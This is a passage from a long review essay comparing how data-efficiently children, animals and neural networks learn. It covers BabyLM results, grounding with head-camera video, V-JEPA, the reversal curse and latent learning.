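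Lan and colleagues gave the same two networks pairs of more complicated questions, with one correct question in each pair. For questions like "Which article did you file without reading?", the LSTM gave the correct version a higher probability in 49% of pairs and the transformer in 31%. For questions like "Which article did you file and read?", the transformer did better, with 69% to the LSTM's 21%. Chance is 50% in both tests. Architecture clearly affected which questions the networks got wrong, but it is hard to argue from these scores that either network had the right bias for English.

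### Using the same connections many times

A smaller change to the transformer may help it learn from scarce text. An ordinary transformer with 12 layers has 12 separate sets of connections, and each word passes through them once. A recursive transformer has one set and uses it repeatedly. If *h*⁽ʳ⁾ is the network's internal state after *r* rounds and *F* is the shared set of connections, then

*h*⁽ʳ⁾ = *F*(*h*⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾).

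More rounds allow more computation on each word without adding connections that could memorise the training text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* tests this design with the ordinary next-token objective. The researchers also shrank the two tables that convert tokens into numbers and back again, which would otherwise hold about 42 million of their small model's 57 million parameters. They averaged scores on three tests, which covered grammar, the properties of everyday things, and predicting the last word of a passage.

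| Training text | Best ordinary transformer | Best recursive transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| 100 million words | 63.5 | 63.9 |

The recursive models did only slightly better with both amounts of text. The ordinary models gained 18 points from ten times as much text. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of words, the recursive model's advantage at 10 million words is equivalent to training on about 10% more text. By comparison, the gap in data between children and language models is a factor of a thousand or more.

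The improvement also seems to require both changes together. At 10 million words, the smaller tables added only 0.1 points to an ordinary transformer, and recursion with full-sized tables added nothing. Together, they raised the score by nearly a point. The version without the smaller tables was trained only once, so these differences could partly be chance. Training ordinary transformers for more passes, to match the recursive model's computation, lowered their scores. Adding rounds of recursion helped only up to 16 rounds.

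Changing the objective may matter more at the smallest scale. After training on 10 million words, the recursive model averaged 52.1 on a wider set of five tests, while the 2025 BabyLM winner, which used adaptive masking, averaged 56.0. Most of that difference comes from one test of keeping track of objects, which the researchers consider unreliable because another model did better on it with less training text.

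### Models with a child's limits

Another approach is to give a model limits more like a child's, then see whether it also makes a child's mistakes. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes versions of GPT-2 with fewer layers, fewer attention heads, smaller internal states, a shorter memory for preceding text, or fewer training steps. None of them produced the patterns found in children's speech.

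This result rules out the idea that any language learner with limited capacity or experience makes the same mistakes as a child. It shows little about architecture in general, because a transformer with fewer layers is still a transformer. The training objective also stayed the same, and the models learned only from text. Unlike GPT-2 at any size, a child who says "want juice" is trying to get something, and her mistakes may reflect what she needs to say as well as the limits of her memory.

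Bazin and colleagues looked at models limited to a child's amount of text, and none consistently reached a human level on tests of syntax. The best scored 86% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. Individual people score close to 90%. On questions and other constructions discussed in the debate over innate grammar, GPT-2 scored between 64% and 69% after training on 10 to 50 million words. Most of the learning happened in the first 10 million words, and more text often didn't help with constructions the models hadn't learned by then.

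Training on text closer to what a child hears had mixed effects. A GPT-2 model trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES and one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia both scored 61% on BLiMP. On the harder constructions, a model trained on 10 million words of mostly spoken language scored 65%, while one trained on Wikipedia scored 49%. The review generally concludes that realistic text helps little, which is fair for the common tests but not for these harder constructions, which matter most to the debate.

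Bazin and colleagues infer that language models and infants learn in different ways, since a good model of an infant should benefit from an infant's input. This inference holds only if speech to children teaches grammar especially well, which may not be true. The review itself cites a study of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't show that architecture is responsible. The models also lacked a child's senses, starting weights and reasons to talk, and any of these could explain why child-directed speech helps children more than it helps models.

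### Whether untrained networks resemble the brain

If architecture alone made transformers brain-like, a transformer should resemble the brain even before training. To test this, researchers record people's brain activity as they read sentences and feed the same sentences to a network. They fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the network's internal states, then test it on other sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Architecture of Language*, found that even untrained networks predicted brain activity well above chance, and suggested that their architecture was partly responsible.

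An untrained network's internal states depend on which words a sentence contains and how many there are, so they might predict brain activity even though the network doesn't understand the sentence. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They reanalysed data that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, mainly recordings of people reading short passages. In those recordings, untrained networks explained no brain activity beyond what sentence length and position in the passage explained. The team also found a flaw in how earlier studies had divided the data. Brain activity changes slowly, so if neighbouring sentences fall on both sides of the split between fitting and testing, a formula can predict the activity for one sentence from its neighbour's without using language. With the data split this way, a simple measure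 of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

This removes most of the evidence for architecture that came from the untrained networks, at least for those recordings. Training does appear to improve the match with brain activity. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that GPT-2 came close to its best match after training on about 100 million words. A child could realistically encounter that much language by age ten, which suggests that this kind of resemblance doesn't require the enormous corpora used to train commercial models. However, their method also relies on fitting brain activity to a network's internal states, so simple features of sentences may contribute to the match here too.

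### Chicks and vision transformers

Comparisons with children are difficult because researchers can't control everything a child sees, but they can control everything a chick sees. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one on a screen. Chicks become attached to such an object, so the researchers could test whether they recognised it from new angles by seeing which screen they approached. The researchers also recreated the chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved, and trained vision transformers on those images alone.

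The transformers learned to recognise the objects from new angles, as the chicks had. A vision transformer has few built-in assumptions about pictures. It divides each picture into patches and has to learn how they relate, while a convolutional network is built to group nearby points. If a transformer can learn this skill from a chick's experience, the skill is poor evidence that a chick needs a special architecture.

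*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), by the same group and a colleague, compared convolutional networks with transformers. Both learned to recognise the objects. The transformers learned to give similar internal states to pictures that came close together in time, which usually show the same object from slightly different angles. The networks that used time in this way also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks. The objective may therefore have been more important than the architecture.

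The chicks and the networks were not tested on equal terms. The researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures to read the answer from a network's internal states, whereas the chicks received no labels. The chicks also had to control their bodies and choose where to go, which the networks did not. Recognising one object from several sides is also very different from learning a language. For early vision, though, this is the most direct test available of whether an ordinary network needs more data than an animal, and the network did not need more.

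### Gwern's proposal about the learning rule

Gwern lists the chick study among several cases in which networks learn from small data about as well as animals do. He doubts that the brain's architecture is special, because the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain and researchers have searched for decades without finding a design that closes the gap between human and machine learning. They also haven't found a learning rule that the brain might use and that clearly beats the standard one. This is a reasonable argument against expecting an easy discovery, but it shows only that researchers' guesses about the brain have not worked so far.

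His own explanation is that brains are enormous networks that change their connections in very large steps and learn from a small amount of varied data. A network that takes small steps tends to settle on the nearest solution, which is often to memorise examples and use superficial cues. Large steps would keep knocking it out of such solutions until it found one that also works in new situations. He thinks a very large network has more paths to better solutions. A brain that learned this way would forget most of its early experience, make strange mistakes for years and then generalise well.

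Gwern draws on a phenomenon called grokking. In some experiments, a small network learning arithmetic first memorises its training problems and fails on all others. Much later, after further training with no apparent progress, it begins to solve new problems. Gwern suspects the right settings would make this happen faster and in much larger networks. He would begin with arithmetic, where one could check whether large steps reduce errors on the hardest problems faster as training data increase.

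The proposal is speculative, and Gwern labels it "unlikely". *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* offers some indirect evidence about size from its experiments with ordinary transformers. With 100 million words of training text, the best ordinary model was the largest one tried. It had 1.2 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as under the Chinchilla recipe, which assumes a single pass over the text. But with 10 million words, models beyond about 30 to 40 million parameters did worse. Gwern would expect this, because those models had ordinary training settings and he thinks a very large network needs much stronger measures against memorisation. He has in mind networks of 10 to 100 trillion parameters trained on about 100 million words, and says there is essentially no research on training language models of that size.

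## Sight, bodies and conversation as learning signals

All the language models described so far learn from text. A child who hears the word "cup" may also be looking at one, holding it or asking for it. Grounding is the link between words and perception, action or social situations. Many researchers suspect that it explains why children can learn language from so few words, but they often merge three claims about different parts of the learner.

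One claim is that children have richer input because they see and touch what people talk about. To test it, researchers can train two networks with the same architecture, objective and words. One network gets pictures that match the words, and the other gets the same pictures in shuffled order, so that only the match differs. If the claim is right, the network with matching pictures will need fewer words to learn equally well.

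Another claim is that the brain has a different objective for the same input. When a cup slides towards the edge of a table, a learner could try to predict the next word it will hear, the colour of every point in the next image, or only whether the cup will fall. Networks trained on the same recordings to predict different things could provide evidence for this claim.

The remaining claim is that a body gives the child control, since she can push the cup off the table herself. As in the experiment with Atari games, testing this requires an active and a passive learner with the same input. Held and Hein ran such a test with kittens in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). The kittens lived in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. There, one kitten walked around while another sat in a basket, which a connecting beam moved in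 the same way. Both saw nearly the same stripes, but only the kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid a visible drop. The others recovered after a few days of moving freely.

Control therefore matters for guiding movement by sight, but this doesn't show that it matters for language. In *Toddling into Language*, Sieratzki and Woll (2002) studied young children with spinal muscular atrophy, who could not crawl or walk, and found that their language was, if anything, ahead of their age. These children could still choose where to look and what to say, so they had some control over their input, but far less than most toddlers.

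Conversation can involve all three. When a toddler says "cup" and her father hands her one, she sees the object she named, gets something like a reward, and makes something happen by speaking.

### What text leaves out

Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese could trace every word to other words without finding out what any of them refers to. Stevan Harnad used this example to argue that a system needs the senses to give its symbols meaning. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) take a middle position in the debate that followed. They think text shows how words relate to one another, but the senses supply what the words stand for. People born blind, for example, learn about animals' appearance from language, and they agree with sighted people about most features but differ about colour.

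*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a concept language models can learn. The researchers used existing ratings of about 4,400 words by more than 4,000 people. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, don't refer to a particular sense. Six concern the senses, including awareness of one's own body, and five concern actions with parts of the body. People had rated, for example, how much they experience a flower by smelling it, and the researchers gave four models the same instructions.

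Two people don't agree perfectly on such ratings either, so the researchers used agreement between people as a benchmark. The table shows for how many features they found no credible evidence that a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
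| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did much worse on the senses and on actions, even when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were. To estimate the effect of visual training, they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, improved most on features that correlated with sight in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine. How strongly a feature correlated with sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement between features for the OpenAI models and 26% for the Google models.

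Xu and colleagues warn that they can't isolate the effect of images, because the companies publish few details of their training. Their results give another reason for caution. In the comparison between individuals, GPT-3.5's ratings of taste fell short of human agreement by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4's by only 0.05. Images are unlikely to have taught GPT-4 much about taste, so something else in its training must have helped a great deal. Gemini was also trained on images and video, but it didn't reach the human benchmark for any of the senses.

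A later experiment makes the gap look less like missing knowledge. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 English words, then tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between the model's and people's patterns of similarity among words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch sensory ratings raised it to 0.58 on English words and also improved the model's motor ratings, which the Dutch data didn't cover. A few thousand ratings can't contain the facts about all the other words, so much of the necessary information was probably in the model already.

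The form of the training mattered too, because the model improved very little at giving ratings when Wu and colleagues turned the human judgements into questions and answers. Some of their numbers need care, since they give two different scores, 0.51 and 0.14, for the original model's ratings of hand actions. But GPT-4o-mini accepts images as well as text, and the original model's ratings of visual experience still had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so visual training evidently doesn't guarantee human-like answers about sight.

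Results in other studies also depend on the task. Hollander, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, used some of the same human ratings and also found that models struggled. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tests 21 newer models on abstract concepts. When people list the properties of such concepts, they often mention feelings, bodily experience and social situations. The models' lists differed greatly from people's in this respect, but the gap was much smaller when the models only had to give ratings. Qiu (2025), however, reports that a human-like structure of concepts can emerge from predicting language alone. These findings are compatible if models represent how concepts relate but don't use sensory features the way people do.

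None of these studies measures how many fewer words a model would need if it were grounded. Still, models that need special training to rate a flower's smell, even after reading far more than any person, don't seem to have learned such things efficiently. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' study, suggests that partial access to the senses could be enough, which would fit with how much blind and deaf people learn.

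### Learning from a child's camera

Studies with head-mounted cameras test richer input more directly, because the recordings show what a child saw as people spoke. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of his waking hours and provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

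The network turned each frame *v* and each utterance *u* into a vector. Its objective was contrastive, which means that it had to match frames with the utterances that came with them. For one frame, the loss is

−log [e^(*s*(*v*, *u*)/τ) / Σ e^(*s*(*v*, *u*′)/τ)],

where *s* is the similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the utterances *u*′ in a batch of examples. The loss is small when a frame is much closer to its own utterance than to the others.

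In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and had to pick the matching picture from four. It was right 62% of the time on 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored 27%, so correct pairing was essential. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67%. On pictures of single objects against a white background, which looked quite unlike the child's home, the first network's score fell to 35%.

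This is good evidence that a simple learner can begin to connect words with objects from a child's experience, without innate knowledge of either. It is much weaker evidence about sample efficiency in language, because the test covered a few common nouns and no grammar, and a model trained on text alone couldn't take it. The network also learned passively from data that the child had shaped by choosing where to turn his head.

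*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 hours of recordings from three children. Several architectures learned from each child's data to match words with objects, so the original result didn't depend on one unusual child or one architecture.

The BabyView dataset, which Long, Sparks and colleagues introduced in 2024, has grown to 868 hours of high-resolution video. Networks trained on it improved with more data but did worse than networks trained on curated datasets, especially in vision. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models* (2025), Tan, Yang and colleagues found that moments when speech matches what is in view, such as hearing "look at the ball" when a ball is visible, are fairly rare compared with the matches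 in standard machine-learning datasets. A child's input is richer than text but messier than captioned pictures, so a learner needs some way to find the useful moments.

A different objective may help with this. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on children's recordings to predict how a scene changes, given an earlier frame and a few patches of a later one. The network learned to judge depth and motion and to identify which parts of a scene form one object, even when trained on only one child's recordings. These abilities come from vision alone, so the result doesn't show that the network would learn words faster.

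### Predicting an internal representation

A video contains far more detail than a learner needs. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and it rarely matters. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed that machines predict an internal representation of what comes next instead of the exact image, a design he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

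His former employer Meta built a version for video, called V-JEPA. During training, a program hides large parts of a clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, *sₓ*. A second encoder receives the whole clip and produces the numbers *s_y* for the hidden part. A smaller network, the predictor, uses *sₓ* and the position of the hidden part to make a guess *ŝ_y*. The loss is the distance between the two,

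*L* = |*ŝ_y* − *s_y*|,

and the learning rule adjusts the predictor and the first encoder to reduce it.

An invented example shows how this could help. Suppose an image has 100 points, each black (0) or white (1). One point shows where a ball has rolled, which the earlier frames determine, and the other 99 show leaves that flicker at random. The best guess for each leaf point is 0.5, so the leaves always add 99 × 0.25 = 24.75 to the squared error. Learning where the ball goes reduces the total only from 25 to 24.75. If the encoder leaves out the leaves, the same knowledge reduces the error from 0.25 to zero.

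The network gains 0.25 from learning about the ball in either case, so a large pixel predictor with enough data should learn about it too. But the leaves add noise to its training, and it may use much of its capacity on details such as their average colour and texture.

Predicting representations has a problem of its own. If both encoders produced zeros for every clip, the prediction would be perfect and the network would have learned nothing. To avoid this, V-JEPA doesn't train the second encoder on the loss. Each weight *w̄* in the second encoder slowly follows the matching weight *w* in the first:

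*w̄* ← *m·w̄* + (1 − *m*)·*w*,

with *m* just below 1. There is no general guarantee that this prevents the collapse, but it usually does in practice.

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) compares predicting representations with predicting pixels, using the same architecture and videos. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each network's internal states to recognise human actions. The classifier was correct 73.7% of the time with the network trained to predict representations and 68.6% with the one trained to predict pixels. The two networks were almost equal on another set of actions, and also when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. Predicting representations seems to make useful information easier to read from the network, but this experiment doesn't show a large saving in data.

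### Surprise at impossible events

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave the video model V-JEPA a similar test in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured its prediction error throughout each. They counted the model as correct if the impossible video produced the larger error, so guessing would score 50%.

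| Test | V-JEPA |
|---|---|
| IntPhys, simple computer-generated scenes | 98% |
| GRASP, simple computer-generated scenes | 66% |
| InfLevel, films of real objects | 62% |

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored much closer to chance than V-JEPA. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language-based models that accept video. V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape, and badly on collisions. Versions trained on only a week of unique video still scored above chance. Garrido and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that babies must be born with knowledge of objects.

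The comparison with other models is less controlled than Bardes and colleagues' experiment. VideoMAEv2 was trained on different videos. The language-based models had to answer a question about the videos, whereas the researchers inferred V-JEPA's answer from its prediction errors. A language-based model might therefore detect something odd but fail to report it. The comparison models are also old by now, so their scores can't show what newer models can do.

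*IntPhys 2* (2025), by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, is a harder test of similar principles, with more varied and realistic scenes. Most of the models tested scored around 50%, while people were nearly perfect. The 98% on the older test therefore seems to reflect some knowledge of objects in simple scenes, which is much less than a general understanding of physics.

V-JEPA learns only from video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes its successor, which was trained first on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms that included the arms' movements. The model could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is an impressive use of a small amount of action data, but people, not the model, operated the arms. The result therefore supports learning from a combination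 of video and other people's actions more than learning through one's own body.

### The BabyLM image and interaction tracks

The BabyLM Challenge offers the least encouraging evidence for grounding. According to Gul and colleagues, no entry in its image track beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry in the interaction track beat the models in the main text track. The image track's single entry in 2025 averaged 19.9, compared with 31.1 for the better baseline.

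The gap between the interaction and text results is smaller than this account suggests. In the 2025 results from Charpentier and colleagues, the winning interaction entry averaged 37.6, while the best competition entry in the text track averaged 36.6. But a text model from the accompanying workshop scored 39.0, and the best text baseline, GPT-BERT, scored 43.5. The interaction winner also used the older GPT-2 architecture, which by itself averaged 36.2, so most of its gap with GPT-BERT probably has nothing to do with interaction.

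*Looking to Learn* (Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) is one of two papers from that year that help explain the results with images. It describes a network that adjusts, for each word, how much it relies on the picture and how much on the text. The network learned without explicit instruction to rely more on pictures for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for words such as "and". The mechanism did little for performance, although this pattern looks sensible. A version without the mechanism did about as well. The full network scored 74.3% on the BLiMP grammar test, against 72.2% for the better baseline, but was ten points behind that baseline on a set of additional grammar tests.

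Ganescu and colleagues blame the pictures' format for much of this. The organisers supplied each picture as a single vector computed by a separate vision network. That vector might capture that a picture contains a dog and a ball but not which one is on the left. Adding an objective that matched captions to pictures, as in the head-camera study, lowered most scores, and the researchers suspect that this objective needs more data to work.

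Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025), in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, came closer to changing only the input. They trained two copies of one network from the same starting weights, one on 50 million words of text and the other on the same text plus captioned pictures. The text-only copy scored 74.8% on BLiMP, and the copy trained with pictures scored 73.8%. The copy trained with pictures did clearly better on tests of keeping track of objects and knowledge of the world.

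This result is consistent with sight helping more with meaning than with grammar. But the copy with pictures was also trained on about 50 million words of captions, and Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the captions could have helped. Training a third copy on the captions without the pictures would have separated the two explanations. An earlier BabyLM study by Klerings and colleagues found that visual training data had no effect on performance in text-only tests.

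### Stories that helped and dialogue that didn't

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 interaction winner. A small GPT-2 model first learned to predict words, then wrote 331,200 short stories from the same fairy-tale opening. A larger teacher model, Llama 3.1, scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for length, raised the total score.

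A student trained on 90 million words before this stage ended up scoring higher than one trained on 500 million words without feedback. The researchers counted the interaction as one million words of input and concluded that it improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of ordinary training. A student trained on only 20 million words learned almost nothing from the feedback, because its stories nearly always scored close to zero.

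The saving is smaller than it sounds, because the student also wrote about 20 million words during the interaction, which took 20 hours of processor time, compared with less than 10 for training on 900 million words. The teacher also judged the final stories, so the student may have partly learned to write what Llama scores highly, and no human readers checked the improvement. The total score had ten possible values, so 331,200 scores carry at most 1.1 million bits, far too little to teach a language. Mayer Martins and colleagues found almost no change in grammar. The rewards seem to have taught the student to use what it had already learned, much as they do in reasoning models.

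In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on something closer to a child's conversations, 10 million words of exchanges between children and their adult caregivers. They then used a larger model to generate a child's replies to the adults, and rewarded the small model in one of four ways, such as for using the same words as those replies or expressing a similar meaning.

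In the main test, the model had to tell a child's real reply from a random one. It scored 64.3% before the rewards and between 60.6% and 63.7% after them. It improved to 68.4% when the researchers trained it directly to prefer real replies from recorded conversations. Replies invented by the larger model hardly helped. The model's grammar score on BLiMP stayed at about 56% under every method, compared with 72% for a baseline trained on the broader BabyLM texts.

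Padovani and colleagues call the study a pilot. Training was sometimes unstable, and they had not searched for the best settings. Still, using real children's replies was the only method that helped on the main test, and it involves no interaction, so the improvement came from better data.

### Whether the failures count against grounding

These failures are strong evidence against the simple theory that adding any pictures or feedback makes a language model learn from much less text. They are weaker evidence against grounding in general, because the experiments left out most of what a child has. Internet captions are strangers' descriptions of photographs, but a mother who says "careful, it's hot" is talking about something her child is about to touch. A teacher model's score rates how good a story was, while a parent who brings the wrong toy shows the child which word the parent misunderstood.

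The tests also favour models trained only on text. In the image track, captions take up half of the 100 million words, so a model has less ordinary language to learn grammar from. Blind children learn grammar well, which suggests that sight should help mainly with learning what words mean. Research cited by Takmaz and colleagues finds that pictures help somewhat when models have very little text. Children's first words also appear when they have heard very little language.

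Sometimes a network doesn't learn to use a richer input because another input is enough to fit the training data. Xie and Alanwar studied this in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In scenes where only the instruction showed which task to do, a robot's controller completed the right task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects had always identified the task during training, it never followed a changed instruction, and a second controller did so in 28% of trials. When the researchers added a visual tag that identified the task in every training image, the network never learned to use it, because the language already fitted the data.

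People usually combine cues from different senses. If sight locates a cup to within 1 centimetre and touch to within 2, the best estimate weights each in proportion to the inverse of its squared error, which gives 80% to sight and 20% to touch. The brain does something close to this, so people can still use touch in the dark. A model that can predict most of a caption from its earlier words gains little from the picture, and next-token prediction doesn't reward it for maintaining a second source as a backup. Richer input may therefore make little difference without a different training objective.

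However, supporters of grounding can't blame crude methods for every failure, because then no result could count against their view. Researchers could now test whether crude picture representations are to blame. The vision network that Takmaz and colleagues used produces 256 vectors for each picture, one for each part, but they averaged these into one because they lacked time and computing power. If the loss of detail is the problem, a model that receives all 256 should learn word meanings from fewer words, and it should lose this advantage when the pictures are shuffled.

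## How far people and models generalise, and why

The experiments described so far mostly measured how much a model learns from a given amount of text or video. Each explanation of the difference between people and models also predicts what would help a model generalise better.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on "Ana manages Ben", and it then can't answer "Who is Ben's manager?" If the training objective is the cause, changing the objective should improve generalisation without any change to the architecture. For example, the developers could also train the model to predict "Ana" from "Ben".

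If the cause is how the model stores and retrieves information, the weights may already be good enough. The same weights should give the right answer with a different memory arrangement, such as one that puts the original sentence in the model's context alongside the question.

If the cause is the data, broader training data should be enough, without a change to the objective or architecture. For example, a model that has read about thousands of managers in both directions should be able to reverse a fact about a new one.

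Several of these remedies may fix the same failure, because one part of a learner can make up for a weakness in another. Good starting weights, such as those that meta-learning finds, could also help. A remedy that works therefore doesn't rule out the other explanations, and one that fails can be more informative.

### People and models learning the same ranking

Han and McClelland taught people and language models the same few invented facts for *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference. The facts ranked Einstein, Elvis Presley and the presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by skill at chess. Learners judged statements such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" true or false, then saw the right answer. The statements compared only neighbours in the ranking and always named the two people in the same order.

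The training statements compared neighbours in a ranking of five people. Each of the four neighbouring pairs appeared in two statements, one with "better" and one with "worse". Human learners went through these eight statements 20 times, then judged 40 statements about all ten possible pairs, in both orders, with no feedback. Some of the 40 reversed a statement they had learned. Others required a chain of reasoning, such as inferring that Lincoln beats Kennedy because Lincoln beats Einstein and Einstein beats Kennedy.

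Han and McClelland tested 72 people and analysed the 54 who had learned the original statements well enough. They compared these participants with three open models of 67 to 70 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on the statements. In a separate experiment, they used in-context learning, putting the statements and answers in the prompt and leaving the models' weights unchanged.

People averaged 90% on the test when Einstein ranked above Presley, as most would expect, and 86% when Presley ranked above Einstein. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%. These averages overstate how well the models generalised, because eight of the 40 statements came from their training and they got all of those right. On reversed statements, the fine-tuned models did no better than guessing. The prompted models did better than the fine-tuned ones but still worse than people, and the unexpected order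 of Einstein and Presley affected them more.

Fine-tuning was also slower, taking 35 rounds to exceed 90% on the original statements, while people took about ten and the prompted models no more than two. The speed of fine-tuning depends on settings such as the step size, so this comparison is less reliable than the one on the test. Excluding the quarter of people who failed to learn the statements also makes people look better relative to the models, all of which learned them.

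Afterwards, 37 of the 54 people reported that they had kept an explicit ranking in mind during the test, although nobody had told them to work one out. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. The rest seem to have remembered the statements separately and looked for the relevant ones each time. However, people chose their own strategies, so the ranking may not have caused all of the difference. Someone who learned the statements thoroughly would find it easier both to build a ranking and to do well on the test.

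Han and McClelland then gave one of the models, Llama 3.1, the ranking in a single line, "A > B > C > D > E", instead of the statements, and its answers were almost perfect. When they gave it only the statements needed for each question, it did about as well as people. The models could therefore use an efficient representation but didn't form one on their own.

This supports the memory explanation, since the same weights did much better with better-organised information. But the researchers had to organise it, and the study can't show why people organise information unprompted. The brain might have an objective that favours simple structures, or the participants might have learned to do so from years of school tests and sports tables. The participants could also think between statements, whereas fine-tuning only makes the right answer more likely. Letting the model write notes as it learned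 would make the comparison fairer.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The fine-tuned models' failure on reversed statements is another case of the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied how far such failures depend on whether the information is in a model's weights or in its prompt. They invented sets of facts, so that pretraining could not help, and either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put them in its prompt.

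One set described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always gave the name before the description, and for others it gave both orders. The test covered only celebrities whose names had always come first, and the model had to choose which of four names matched a description. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong because it tended to choose names it had learned to produce as answers during training. With all the facts in its prompt, the same model was almost always right.

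The difference between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller with a richer set of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, all with nonsense names. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of these facts, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. For example, training on the fact that eagles have wings can help a model infer that eagles are birds, even if the training text doesn't state it. Putting the facts in the prompt still gave better results on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts. It hardly helped when the training text stated only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

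Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by asking the model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training text, then adding these to the training set. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrities, and better in many of the other tests. The objective and the architecture stayed the same, and the added text only stated existing information about the invented world in the forms that later questions would need.

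This is good evidence that different data can remove the failure. It is weaker evidence that breadth alone can, because the researchers had already decided which inferences would be useful and included examples of reversals in their instructions to the model. The study also tested only one model, from 2024. Still, people may do something similar when they think over what they have heard. If so, part of what looks like better generalisation in people would be extra practice on the same experience.

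### Latent learning and episodic memory

Psychologists have studied a related ability in rats since the 1920s. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past the food and water in a maze. If the experimenter returns it to the maze hungry, it goes straight to the food, so it must have learned where the food was when it had no use for that information. Psychologists call this **latent learning**, which means learning information that the current task doesn't require.

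Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks usually lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one result. In their example, a model trains on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question "Who did Plato teach?" The model has also learned to reverse other facts when they are in the prompt. The table shows the answers they expect from the model.

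| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

In their notation, *f*(*x*, *t*) is the right answer to a task *t* after an experience *x*. Training on *f*(*x*, *t*) teaches a network to give that answer later, even when *x* is no longer in the prompt. It doesn't generally teach *f*(*x*, *t*′) for a different task *t*′, even though the network could work out that answer if *x* were in the prompt.

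They tested this by training networks from scratch. In one experiment, a transformer learned thousands of codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. For some codes, a few symbols appeared in the definition but never in the practice messages. The network could recite these definitions, and it could encode the unpractised symbols when the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it nearly always failed to encode them.

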